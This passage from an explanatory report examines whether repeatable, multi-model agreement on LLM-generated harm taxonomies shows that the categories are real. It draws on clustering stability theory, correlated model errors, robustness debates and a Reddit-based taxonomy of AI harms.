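The software results apply only partly to attacks. Annotators agreed more when the words in a text pointed to its category, as in reports about fairness tools, and less when they had to infer an error from code. Models are therefore more likely to disagree about a request for malware hidden in a story about a school project, where they have to infer the harm, than about an open request for an insult.

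### Three models and 21 clusters of climate comments

Public comments on a contested subject resemble harm reports more than bug reports do. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse*, sorted about 116,000 TikTok comments by how people argue about the climate. They used *k*-means to form 21 clusters, and GPT-5 grouped these into six broader types, such as doomism and conspiratorial denial, plus a group for noise.

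Over ten random starts of *k*-means, the average ARI between runs was 0.741. After grouping into broader types, the runs agreed on 82.8% of assignments, or roughly 0.8 after correcting for chance. The ARI and agreement figures are on different scales, so they don't show how much the broader types improved stability.

Gao and colleagues tested the grouping by giving the 21 clusters to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model assigned every cluster to one of the six types or to noise without seeing GPT-5's choices.

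| Models compared | Clusters with the same assignment | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 of 21 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 (original) | 16 of 21 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 (original) | 15 of 21 | 0.64 |

These three counts together imply that all three models agreed on 15 clusters, the two newer models agreed with each other but not with GPT-5 on four, only Claude differed on one, and all three gave different answers on the last. A team that ran just the two newer models would get a kappa of 0.88 and might think the grouping was almost settled, even though a third capable model placed several clusters differently.

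GPT-5 may have misplaced the four clusters, or the newer models may share a tendency that GPT-5 lacks. The difference in tasks may also have contributed, because GPT-5 had to invent the types while the newer models chose from a finished list. GPT-5.5 matched a competitor's model more often than it matched its own predecessor.

The placement of a single cluster can matter a good deal for safety. One cluster contains comments from people who feel afraid and hopeless about the future. GPT-5 put it in the noise group with emoji and thank-you replies, and Gao and colleagues left that group out of their main analyses. They don't say whether the newer models disagreed with this placement. If a pipeline for harm reports made the same choice, its results would leave out messages from distressed users.

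Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy is "not uniquely determined" and that another model or prompt could produce different groups. Their test probably understates the effect of a new model, because the newer models couldn't add, remove or redefine a type.

### Lists of facts from six models

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025), a study of factual knowledge, compares a change of model with other changes more directly. The researchers asked models for all the facts they could produce about ancient Babylon. They started each run with one name, such as Hammurabi, then asked about every new name in the answers until no more appeared. They counted two names from different runs as a match if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

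| What changed between runs | Names with a match in the other run | Exact overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.3% | 0.33 |
| The starting name | 57.9% | 0.33 |
| The temperature, from 0 to 1 | 57.2% | 0.32 |
| The model | 49.7% | 0.27 |

Changing the labelling model had more effect than changing the starting name or the temperature, which made little difference. But the new model raised the share of names with no match only to about 50%, from about 42% when nothing changed. The paper calls the starting name a "seed", which is different from the random seed in a clustering program.

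However, the figure for models is too favourable because it excludes three of the six models, which never finished. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, had listed about 440,000 names when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours, compared with about 1,700 in a typical run of GPT-4.1-mini. Many of the extra names were off-topic or invented.

Harm categories may well depend more on the model than facts about Babylon do, because a group of attacks can have several reasonable names and boundaries, while Hammurabi has a standard name that appears many times in every model's training data. The evidence from attacks is less encouraging, since the six models that sorted attack prompts in *The Art of the Jailbreak* agreed very little overall.

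### What agreement between models can prove

The argument that a category must be real because different models produce it depends on two premises: that the models found the same category, and that they would be unlikely to do so if the attacks didn't contain it.

Similar wording alone does not establish the first premise. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average cosine similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

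Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these numbers are less striking than they look. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models and found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they shared a subject, a length and a style. If a team counts two categories as the same whenever their similarity exceeds 0.70, it could wrongly match about half of the pairs that express different ideas.

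The 50 most similar answers came from eight models. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers, and from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, so the result is closer to distinct answers.

This criticism does not account for the whole effect. In the original study, pairs of answers exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The 43 models also clearly favour certain ideas. When asked for a metaphor about time, they compared it to a river in 90.2% of their answers. But people have made this comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would make it today.

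Different labelling models may choose "hate speech" or "fraud" because these are the usual names for familiar harms. The models may also have learned similar lists of harms from safety training and developers' usage policies, which would make shared names more likely. A shared name is therefore weak evidence that the models grouped the same attacks.

### Mistakes that models share

The second premise fails if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

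| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

On the HELM questions, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, so using models from different companies may help little. Accuracy had a larger effect, and when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. A team that picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore be picking three that make unusually similar mistakes.

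A majority vote gains less accuracy when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Shared mistakes must explain much of this result, because 15 models that were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach about 98% by majority vote. Counting weaker models' votes equally can by itself pull a vote below the best model.

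For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the correct answer was often outvoted. A category that only one labelling model proposes could likewise be a real hazard that the others missed.

These tests had fixed answers, so they apply most directly to sorting attacks into a finished list of categories. When models invent the categories, there is often no single correct answer, and the models can share other kinds of mistakes. For example, they might all file animal abuse under "violence", or all create a "terrorism" category from a few attacks that only mention the news. Adding another similar model would then make the team more confident without improving the taxonomy.

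### How much a second or third model adds

Shared mistakes weaken the evidence from agreement but don't remove it. Suppose a labelling model reports a category 80% of the time when the attacks contain it and 20% of the time when they don't. One report is four times as likely if the attacks contain the category. If their mistakes are independent, three models are 4³, or 64, times as likely to all report the category when the attacks contain it.

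Now suppose that in 40% of cases the models all repeat one common answer, and otherwise answer independently. The same assumption reproduces Kim and colleagues' HELM result, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6. With *n* models, the factor becomes

(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2ⁿ).

| Models that all report the category | Factor with independent answers | Factor with 40% common answers |
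|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 64 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 256 | 7.0 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 4.8 |

If the team initially gave the category a 20% chance of being real, one report would raise this to 50%. Three independent reports would raise it to 94%, but three partly dependent ones only to 65%.

The factor even falls slightly after the third model. If ten models answered independently, they would all report a real category only about 11% of the time. Complete agreement among ten therefore suggests that they were repeating a common answer, in which case their agreement is little more evidence than one model's report. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, and Kim and colleagues measured shared wrong answers, not shared categories. But no amount of agreement can make the team certain that a category is real if the models may be repeating a common answer.

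### The philosophical dispute about robustness

Philosophers of science have debated the same argument under the name of robustness. Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) describes the long tradition of using several methods to establish that something exists. The biologist Richard Levins had applied the idea to simplified models of nature in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He argued that if different models give the same result despite their different false assumptions, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions.

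Orzack and Sober criticised the method in 1993. According to *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010), they concluded that robustness lacks a proper definition. Levins's phrase does leave open what makes two lies independent, and this is the main difficulty for labelling models.

In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish two meanings of independence. Lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories, or they can be probabilistically independent. The first kind alone is not enough to justify an argument from robustness. Models from two companies may have different designs but have learned from much of the same text, so when one makes a mistake, the other can be more likely to make it too.

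Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that a well-known defence of robustness relies on full independence, which is unfeasible for models. Harris also tries a weaker independence condition and finds that the argument still fails in most cases, if not all.

*Derivational Robustness and Independence* replies that agreement between models can strengthen a result even if the models are not fully independent. The benefit disappears if both models share a false assumption that produces the result. Very high confidence requires strict independence. This fits the calculation above, in which a second model nearly doubled the weight of the evidence but ten models fell far short of proof.

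Jonah Schupbach proposed judging a new test by whether it can rule out a rival explanation for the agreement so far, rather than by whether it is independent. Suppose three models all report a "fraud" category. The attacks may contain fraud, but the prompt may have listed fraud as an example, the models may add it to every list of harms, or they may all have received the same badly formed cluster. Adding a fourth model with the same prompt and clusters would rule out none of these three rival explanations.

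Other tests can rule out these explanations. Removing the example from the prompt tests the first. Removing every attack that people have identified as fraud tests the second, because a category that still appears can't have come from those attacks. Mu and colleagues did a similar check with their hard-disk test. Using a different clustering method tests the third.

When Gao and colleagues tried HDBSCAN on their climate comments, it left 90.2% of them unclustered, and nearly all the rest fell into two of the six types. The other four may still be real, because HDBSCAN leaves out anything in a sparse region. But the result does mean that agreement among three language models on the *k*-means clusters can't show that the clusters themselves are sound.

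Schupbach's approach also has critics. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines its limits for models. One practical limit is that a team can test only the explanations it thinks of.

Keeping only what several runs agree on also shrinks the set. When Giordano and Razniewski kept just the names that appeared in all of three runs by one model, the share with a match in another such set rose from 58.3% to 75%, but each set contained only 564 to 689 names, compared with about 1,670 in a single run. Obscure names were less likely to recur. A team that requires agreement between models would probably lose rare hazards in the same way, so a human should review categories that only one model found before the team drops them.

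## Why repeatable categories can still be wrong

A category that appears in every run seems to reflect something real in the attacks. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025), a study of clustering short texts, states the usual assumption that an algorithm should consistently recover any underlying structure in the data. *ERICA* (2026) cites work that goes further, treating stability as the best immediate way to judge whether a clustering is valid.

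Even if real structure in a collection of attacks produces consistent categories, a safety team can't infer that structure from consistency alone, because something other than the attacks may make a category recur. A program that ignored its input and always answered "fraud, harassment, privacy" would have a theme churn of 0 on any collection, even one that contained no attacks. Real pipelines are less crude, but a labelling model can have fixed tendencies with a similar effect. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) found that models agree with themselves more than with each other, so repeating one model can't expose these tendencies.

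### When clustering is stable

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál asked what makes a clustering algorithm stable when it has plenty of data. They assumed a perfect optimiser, which always finds the grouping with the lowest cost, such as the lowest sum of squared distances in *k*-means. They imagined two separate samples from the same source, like two batches of attacks that a red team collects under the same conditions. Instability is the expected disagreement between the two resulting groupings:

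instability = E[*d*(*C*₁, *C*₂)].

The distance *d* can be one minus the Rand index.

If one grouping is clearly the best, instability provably falls to zero as the samples grow. But if a symmetry in the data turns one best grouping into a different, equally good one, instability stays above zero however large the samples are.

The proof of the first part is short. In a large sample, the cost of each grouping is close to its cost over the whole source, so the best grouping in the sample is close to the best one overall, *C*\*. Both samples lead to groupings near *C*\*, and

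*d*(*C*₁, *C*₂) ≤ *d*(*C*₁, *C*\*) + *d*(*C*\*, *C*₂),

so the two groupings must also be near each other. The argument never uses the number of clusters in the data. The analyst can ask for far too many or too few, and the result will still be stable as long as there is a single best answer.

Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters. But for any *k*, the single best way to divide them into *k* groups is to cut the line into equal pieces, so the result is stable. If requests varied evenly from mild insults to death threats, an analyst who asked for four categories would get the same four levels of severity from every large sample, and the results would be just as repeatable with seven.

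### Three kinds of attack, two categories

A stable result can miss a category. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of romance scams, blackmail messages and death threats. Their embeddings form three tight clumps on a line, with the scams at 0, the blackmail at 1 and the death threats at 2. The analyst asks for two clusters.

Two of the clumps have to merge. If each clump counts as one point, merging two that are a distance *x* apart adds *x*²/2 to the within-cluster sum of squares. Blackmail is at distance 1 from both the scams and the death threats, so merging it with either adds 0.5. In a real sample, the clumps will differ slightly in size, and the algorithm will merge blackmail with the smaller of its two neighbours. One batch of attacks might therefore give the categories "extracting money" and "death threats", while the next gives "romance scams" and "intimidation".

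If the death threats are at 2.2 instead of 2, merging them with blackmail adds 1.2²/2, or 0.72, to the squared error, while merging blackmail with the scams still adds 0.5. With enough attacks, every sample then produces the categories "extracting money" and "death threats".

| Position of the death threats | Cost of merging blackmail with scams | Cost of merging blackmail with death threats | Mean ARI between samples | ARI with the three true groups |
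|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The small move raises stability from 0.55 to 1.00, but recovery stays at 0.57 because the taxonomy still has no category for blackmail. Asking for three clusters would also give perfect stability, and the categories would be right. A team that chose the number of categories by stability alone would have no reason to prefer three to two.

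Ben-David and colleagues also give an example with too many clusters. The data form two groups of equal size, spread evenly over the ranges 0 to 4 and 12 to 16, and the analyst asks for three clusters. The algorithm has to cut one group in half, and the result is unstable because cutting either group is equally good. If one group is slightly larger, cutting that group is the single best solution, and the result is stable.

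Suppose fraud is the larger group, with 51% of the attacks, and harassment is the other. By a rough calculation, about a third of samples of 1,000 attacks would produce two categories for harassment and one for fraud, but only about one in 200 samples of 40,000 would. The larger collection gives a much more repeatable taxonomy, but fraud gets two categories and harassment gets one only because attackers tried fraud slightly more often.

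### What changes with ordinary *k*-means

Ordinary *k*-means doesn't always find the optimal clustering. In *Clustering stability* (2010), von Luxburg called the 2006 result "distressing", but argued that its most pessimistic interpretation depends on assuming an algorithm that does.

In the example with clumps at 0, 1 and 2.2, if *k*-means starts from one scam and one blackmail message, it assigns the death threats to the blackmail centre and stops at the worse arrangement. If it starts from any other pair of different clumps, it finds the better one. About a third of starts from two different clumps therefore give a different result from the rest, so the team could learn from a rerun that something is wrong.

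The restarts built into most software bring *k*-means closer to a perfect optimiser, so it wrongly merges the scams with the blackmail almost every time. Ward's method, which the STAR team used on its attacks, has no random starts and would always merge them.

Von Luxburg also describes conditions in which stability does help find the right number of clusters. If the true clusters are well separated and each contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they began. With the right number of centres, each cluster has one and the result is the same each time. With too many, the extra centre splits different clusters on different runs. The proof covers two well-separated, bell-shaped groups on a line. Asking for two clusters gives a stable result, while asking for three splits one group on about half the runs and the other group on the rest.

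When the analyst asks for too few clusters, small details can determine whether the result is stable. Von Luxburg gives an example with three groups at the corners of a right-angled triangle and two requested clusters. If the groups are equal in size, *k*-means nearly always merges the same two. If one group contains 60% of the points, *k*-means merges different pairs on different runs.

Having too few categories is the harder problem for a safety team, because one hazard can be hidden inside another and the theory gives no reliable warning of it. Having too many usually means some are duplicates, which a reader can spot and merge.

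The favourable results also apply only when the true number of clusters is small, around ten, not a hundred, and the clusters are compact enough for a centre to represent them. A pipeline that begins by forming hundreds of small clusters does not meet the first condition. Von Luxburg was still "cautiously optimistic" about using stability to choose the number of clusters. *Clustering is Easy When ....What?* (2015) later described the conclusions of such theoretical work as "mainly negative". The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because von Luxburg's optimism depends on well-separated clusters, which attack data may not have.

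### Repeated fits and known topics

Real collections of attacks don't come with a list of the correct categories, so researchers use simulated texts to measure both stability and recovery. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell, Tuke and Humphries did this with LDA, the older method based on word counts.

They invented ten topics over a vocabulary of 1,000 words and used them to generate 50 collections of 1,000 documents. They fitted LDA to each collection 50 times with different seeds, telling it the correct number of topics. They then repeated the whole procedure for five kinds of topics, from completely separate to heavily overlapping. For each collection, they calculated the mean and the variance of the similarity scores and combined them into one measure:

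instability = √((1 − mean)² + variance²).

It is 0 when every comparison is perfect. They calculated it once for comparisons between fits and once for comparisons with the true topics.

For all five kinds of topics, the LDA fits were closer to each other than to the truth when measured by full word probabilities. When measured by only each topic's ten most likely words, this held for four of the five. The exception was the completely separate topics, where the fits' top words matched the true ones slightly better than they matched each other. This result is hard to interpret because each of those topics gave the same probability to 100 words, so the "true" top ten depends on how the software breaks ties.

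There is a simple reason why repeated fits can agree with each other more than with the truth. All the fits of one collection share its accidents, such as a word that happened to appear unusually often, and they share the habits of the method. Suppose each fit misses the truth by a shared error *b* plus a random error with variance *σ*², independent between fits. The mean squared differences are

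between two fits: 2*σ*²

between a fit and the truth: *b*² + *σ*².

If every fit has the same error *b* plus independent random error with variance *σ*², the mean squared difference is 2*σ*² between two fits and *b*² + *σ*² between a fit and the true value. Fits are therefore closer to each other than to the true value whenever *b*² is larger than *σ*². If *b* is 2 and *σ* is 1, the two figures are 2 and 5. Averaging 100 fits would reduce the second figure only to 4.01, because averaging removes nearly all the random error but leaves the shared error. Rerunning a pipeline on the same attacks likewise can't remove an error that every run shares.

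The conditions favoured LDA in some ways, since the researchers generated the documents by the process LDA assumes and supplied the number of topics. But harm pipelines usually rely on embeddings and language models, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to them.

### Stable lists of the wrong genes

Language models can also repeat an answer perfectly even when it is poor. In *When Stability Fails*, Nazia Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity in lung cancer tissue. In one task, each model picked the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes, repeating the task ten times at temperature zero. Riasat compared the lists with a reference ranking from a standard statistical program.

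| Model | Jaccard between its own runs | Jaccard with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All three models were perfectly stable, so stability could not distinguish the list that matched the reference from the one that shared no genes with it. GPT-5.2's Jaccard index of 0.14 means that it chose five of the 20 reference genes, while random picks from the 127 would include about three on average.

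The reference is an imperfect standard because it ranked genes only by statistical significance, while the prompt also included effect size as a criterion. GPT-5.2 may have scored poorly partly because it followed the prompt. High stability is also unsurprising at temperature zero, and the study used only one table.

Claude made a clearer error in a different ranking task. Its answers contained 20 gene identifiers per run that weren't in the table, and such identifiers kept recurring across runs. No ranking rule can justify including them. The equivalent in red teaming is a category that appears in every run but has no matching attacks, which a reader could discover by looking for attacks that fit it.

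### Consistent answers to another question

A model can also measure something real that isn't what the team wanted to know. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) studied 348 responses to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation. Each respondent had submitted a free text and answered survey questions about their concerns. A language model rated each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, rights and explainability.

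Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation measure of at least 0.994. But the model's safety ratings correlated at only 0.029 with the respondents' own survey answers, and the other two ratings at only 0.176 and 0.097.

The prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. An organisation can write at length about a risk because regulators expect it to, without being especially worried. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth either, since survey answers also depend on wording and setting. Their result therefore shows that the two measures differ, but not which is better.

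The differences depended on who wrote the text. Business associations sounded one standard deviation more concerned in their texts than in the survey, while public authorities sounded less concerned. Harm reports could have the same problem if companies and individuals describe similar incidents differently. A pipeline might then consistently group reports by type of author, and the team would mistake those groups for types of harm.

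Clustering can also group texts by surface features instead of by the intended category. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, the pipeline that clustered embeddings did better when surface cues in a text revealed its category. It was more likely to do badly when the category depended on a hidden cause, such as why a software build had failed. Attackers often hide the harm behind a story, so every run could group attacks by their fictional framing instead of by harm.

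High accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of error. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias later results if its mistakes are related to what the researchers are studying. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks concern animal abuse, and a model labels all 50 as "violence" in every run and labels the rest correctly. The model is 95% accurate and perfectly stable, but its count for animal abuse is always zero.

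### Real harms that come and go

The reverse mistake is to dismiss a category because it appears in only some runs. A rare hazard can come and go between runs even if its attacks are easy to recognise. Suppose the clustering algorithm requires at least 15 attacks to form a category, and the collection contains 16 about animal abuse. If each attack has an independent 10% chance of falling outside the dense region in any run, at least 15 remain inside in only 51% of runs. A team that runs the pipeline once therefore has almost an even chance of missing the category, even though the same 16 attacks are in the collection every time. With 160 such attacks, the category would practically never fall below the minimum.

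Hazards that overlap two others are also likely to move between categories. With the death threats at 2, blackmail was a tight, distinct clump of attacks, but it joined the scams in about half of the samples and the death threats in the rest. This happened because two categories were requested and blackmail lay halfway between the scams and the death threats. Publishing someone's address to frighten them could move between "privacy" and "harassment" for the same reason.

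Other harms shade into each other, so many examples lie close to any boundary drawn between them. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that the share of points close to the cluster boundaries limits how unstable a clustering can be. High instability therefore implies that many attacks lie near a boundary. The harms on either side are still real. Insults and threats differ in ways that matter, even if a team has hundreds of messages that could count as either.

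They also showed that the reverse isn't true in general, because a boundary can pass through a crowded region and still be stable. Von Luxburg considers such cases rather artificial and expects them to be rare in practice.

*Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a language-model agent studied how intensifiers, words such as "very", lose their original meaning. Two of three runs found three routes by which this happens, while the third merged two of them. The word counts were stable across all three runs, so the difference came from how the agent interpreted them. A majority vote among runs can't settle whether there are two routes or three, or whether blackmail deserves its own harm category.

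### What a stability test can rule out

Defenders of stability tests can accept that repeatable categories may be wrong. Their strongest point is that a single run doesn't show how much of the result is due to chance. Magsarjav and colleagues still recommend repeated fitting because it shows whether a topic is typical of the model or specific to one seed. According to R Documentation, clusters whose average Jaccard similarity is below 0.6 over repeated samples should not be trusted.

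Some tests on artificial data support the defence. *Omada* is a tool that groups patients by gene activity, and its developers ran it on simulated patients who all belonged to one class. Stability averaged 45% and never exceeded 55%, below their recommended minimum of 60%, so the result was a correct warning against looking for groups. A low score on a limited dataset can therefore be useful. This is consistent with the example of evenly spread points, which concerns very large samples and a perfect optimiser.

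In the LDA simulations, instability also gave some indication of the true number of topics, which was ten. It generally reached a minimum, levelled off or visibly changed near that number, though the signal was weak when topics overlapped heavily. On a real collection of newsgroup posts with 20 labelled categories, two of the three instability measures were lowest near 20 topics, while the third was lowest at 13, the smallest number tried.

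*Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (2026) notes that simple clusterings are often disproportionately stable without being informative, and recommends a second test on held-out data. One version of this test is to cluster half of the data, train a program to predict the clusters, and check its predictions on the other half. This can reveal categories that fit only chance patterns in one half. But it would not reveal the missing blackmail category, because with the death threats at 2.2, both halves would merge blackmail with the scams and the predictions would be perfect. *scICER*, a tool for checking the stability of cell clusters, comes with separate advice to check that rare cell types have not been lost.

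Made-up but plausible numbers can illustrate how much a team learns from one rerun. Suppose a category has three equally likely explanations. The attacks may contain it, a fixed feature of the pipeline may produce it, or it may have arisen by chance. The category has a 90% chance of reappearing in a rerun under either of the first two explanations, and a 10% chance under the third.

| Explanation | Before the rerun | If the category reappears | If it doesn't |
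|---|---|---|---|
| The attacks contain it | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| A habit of the pipeline | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| Chance | 33% | 5% | 82% |

A category that reappears across runs is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is equally likely to be real or an artifact of the pipeline. A disappearance is more informative because it makes chance by far the best explanation. A stability test is therefore worth running, even though passing it does little to show that a category is real.

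If a real category for a rare hazard has only a 50% chance of reappearing, as in the example with 16 attacks, the probability that a proposed category is real stays at 33% whether or not it reappears. The team would learn more from reading the 16 attacks.

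## What one generated taxonomy can be said to have found

A team that reports that its pipeline found a category of fraud attacks may be making several claims at once. It may mean that such attacks exist, that they belong together, or that the boundary around them is right. It may also mean that fraud makes up a certain share of the collection, that nobody had listed it before, that it is a serious risk to users, or that the list of categories is complete. If a rerun gives different categories, some of these claims become much weaker, while others are unaffected.

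### A taxonomy built from Reddit posts

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit posts. They collected 5.7 million posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest share of posts about AI harms. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite then selected about 575,000 that seemed to describe a harm or a serious worry. These posts show what people complain about, whereas red-team attacks show what an attacker can make a model do.

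The model summarised each post and extracted short phrases describing the problems in it, producing 1.6 million phrases. It merged them in batches of 200 until 43,000 remained. The researchers gave the 20,000 most common ones to the model in a single prompt and asked for a "granular, comprehensive and actionable" hierarchy with two levels. Each main category had to have two to eight subcategories, and each subcategory's definition had to give a mechanism, an impact and the limits of the category. The model returned 12 main categories and 47 subcategories.

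Eleven of the twelve main categories have four subcategories, and the other has three. The prompt allowed any number from two to eight, and there is no obvious reason why privacy violations, software crashes and emotional distress should all divide into four. A more likely explanation is that the labelling model tends to divide categories into four. Rowe and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method reveals four distinct types of privacy harm where an expert taxonomy has one. The posts may well contain all four problems, but the number of subcategories is weak evidence about privacy because nearly every other category also has four.

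The definitions have a similar weakness. Many state how a subcategory differs from its neighbours, which makes the boundaries look settled, but the prompt required these statements whether or not the posts supported them.

Rowe and colleagues call the taxonomy a "scouting tool" for directing closer research, not a definitive list. They name a comparison across models, prompts and parameters as future work, because it would show how much of the result comes from the posts and how much from the model. Their list of costs also includes a taxonomy built from 12 months of posts, but they don't compare it with the 18-month one. Building the 18-month taxonomy and assigning the posts to it cost about $127, out of $3,515 for the whole project.

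### Which claims depend on the grouping

| Claim | Instability that undermines it | Instability that leaves it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Such attacks exist | None, if someone has read the attacks | Any change of name, grouping or level |
| They belong together | The attacks scatter over several categories | A new name for the same group |
| The boundary is right | Borderline attacks change category | A new name, or changes in distant categories |
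| The category is this common | Attacks move in or out, or categories split or merge | A new name |
| The category is new | Names or levels of detail vary, so an old category looks new | A few borderline attacks change category |
| It is a serious risk in use | A merger mixes mild and severe attacks | Most changes, because the evidence comes from outside the taxonomy |
| The list is complete | A category appears in some runs only | New names, or moves between listed categories |

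Two of the Reddit subcategories show how one of these claims can be true when another is not. "Grief from AI Companion Discontinuation or Persona Drift" has 8,477 posts about the distress people feel when an update changes or removes a chatbot they are attached to. "Gig Economy Algorithmic Management Injustices" has 34,023 posts, mostly from delivery drivers and paid data labellers who object to the software that sets their pay, jobs or ratings.

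### Existence and membership

One clear example is enough to establish that a harm exists. A Reddit user wrote of still being brought to tears by the loss of a particular model, and that account would be equally good evidence if a rerun filed it under "software updates". Red teaming provides stronger evidence because the team has the exact transcript. If a model gave instructions for stealing passwords, putting the attack in a different category doesn't change that. People can still disagree about whether the output was harmful, or whether the attack would work a second time.

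The Reddit evidence is harder to check because Rowe and colleagues paraphrase their quotations and are releasing summaries instead of the original text, to protect the people who wrote the posts. Two researchers compared 100 summaries with the originals and judged 93 factual.

The gig-work complaints exist too, but it's less clear that they all concern AI. One driver accepted an order at 2.45 pm, was told to collect it by 2.43 pm, and then lost points for lateness. That could be an ordinary clock error. Someone who knows how the delivery software works could tell whether AI was involved, but no one could learn this by rerunning the taxonomy.

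The case for grouping the posts together is stronger for grief. Posts in this subcategory rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. These dates come from outside the taxonomy, so they give a reason for grouping the posts that doesn't depend on the labelling model. But a broader category for anger about model changes would probably have risen in the same weeks, so the dates don't support this grouping over a broader one.

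The gig-work posts share a type of worker more than a type of harm. Their category covers wage errors, arbitrary ratings and sudden account deactivations. Another run could easily put the wage errors under financial harm and the deactivations under "Wrongful Account Bans and Access Revocation", a category already in the taxonomy. A labour inspector would want these posts together, while an engineer working on account appeals would want every wrongful ban in one place.

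### Where the boundary lies

One post that Rowe and colleagues discuss as companion grief comes from a user who rejects the idea of an "AI friend" and misses only the old model's tone. The post fits at least as well in two other subcategories of the taxonomy, one for software updates that break existing uses and one for changes made without users' consent. A new seed could move many posts like this one to other subcategories without affecting those that describe bereavement.

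Two researchers rated whether all, some or none of the model's labels were correct for each of 60 posts. They agreed on 43 posts (71.7%). Cohen's kappa was only 0.31, but Gwet's AC₁, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65. These scores imply chance agreement of about 59% under kappa and about 20% under AC₁. Rowe and colleagues favour AC₁ because kappa can be very low when nearly all the ratings are the same.

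Even the higher score is weak evidence about the boundaries between categories, because the researchers were judging labels the model had already chosen. Two people who each had to choose from all 59 categories and subcategories would probably have agreed less often. After the researchers settled their differences, they counted 89.2% of the 129 labels as correct. That overall figure is encouraging, but about two labels per category are too few to show whether the model labels grief or gig work accurately.

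### How common the category is

Grief over companions accounts for about 1.5% of the selected posts. This percentage depends first on how well the model identified posts about harm. In the published accuracy test, 35 of 50 selected posts described an AI harm, as did one of 50 rejected posts. Rowe and colleagues report a recall of 0.97, meaning that the model kept 97% of the harm posts in this test.

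The test used equal numbers of selected and rejected posts, but in the full collection the model rejected about nine posts for every one it selected. If one in 50 of the rejected posts describes a harm, the model missed about 104,000 such posts. It correctly kept about 402,000, so its recall would be about 0.80. The one-in-50 rate is based on a single missed post, so the true recall could be considerably higher or lower.

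The structure of the taxonomy also affects the counts. "Model Training Data Consent Violations" is under privacy, although its definition begins with the scraping of copyrighted artwork. A rerun that put it under intellectual property would raise that category from 9,157 posts to 17,248 without changing any post's label. For eleven of the twelve main categories, the reported total is exactly the sum of its label counts. Unless every post has at most one label per category, these totals count some posts twice, and the 45% share reported for user frustration is too high.

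Comparisons between months are safer than the totals because the same model applied the same definitions to every post. A change of taxonomy therefore can't have caused the rise in grief posts in August 2025. But the researchers chose the subreddits from posts written in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. This could leave out communities that complained a lot in early 2025 but posted little by then, so some of the overall growth in harm posts may come from the selection.

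Even perfect counts of red-team attacks would mostly reflect what the attackers chose to try. A team that pays people to look for privacy leaks will collect many privacy attacks, even if ordinary users rarely encounter the problem.

### Whether the category is new

A category can be new because no earlier list contains it or because the harm began recently. Rowe and colleagues claim that both subcategories are new in the first sense, based on a comparison of their taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list of 24 types of risk.

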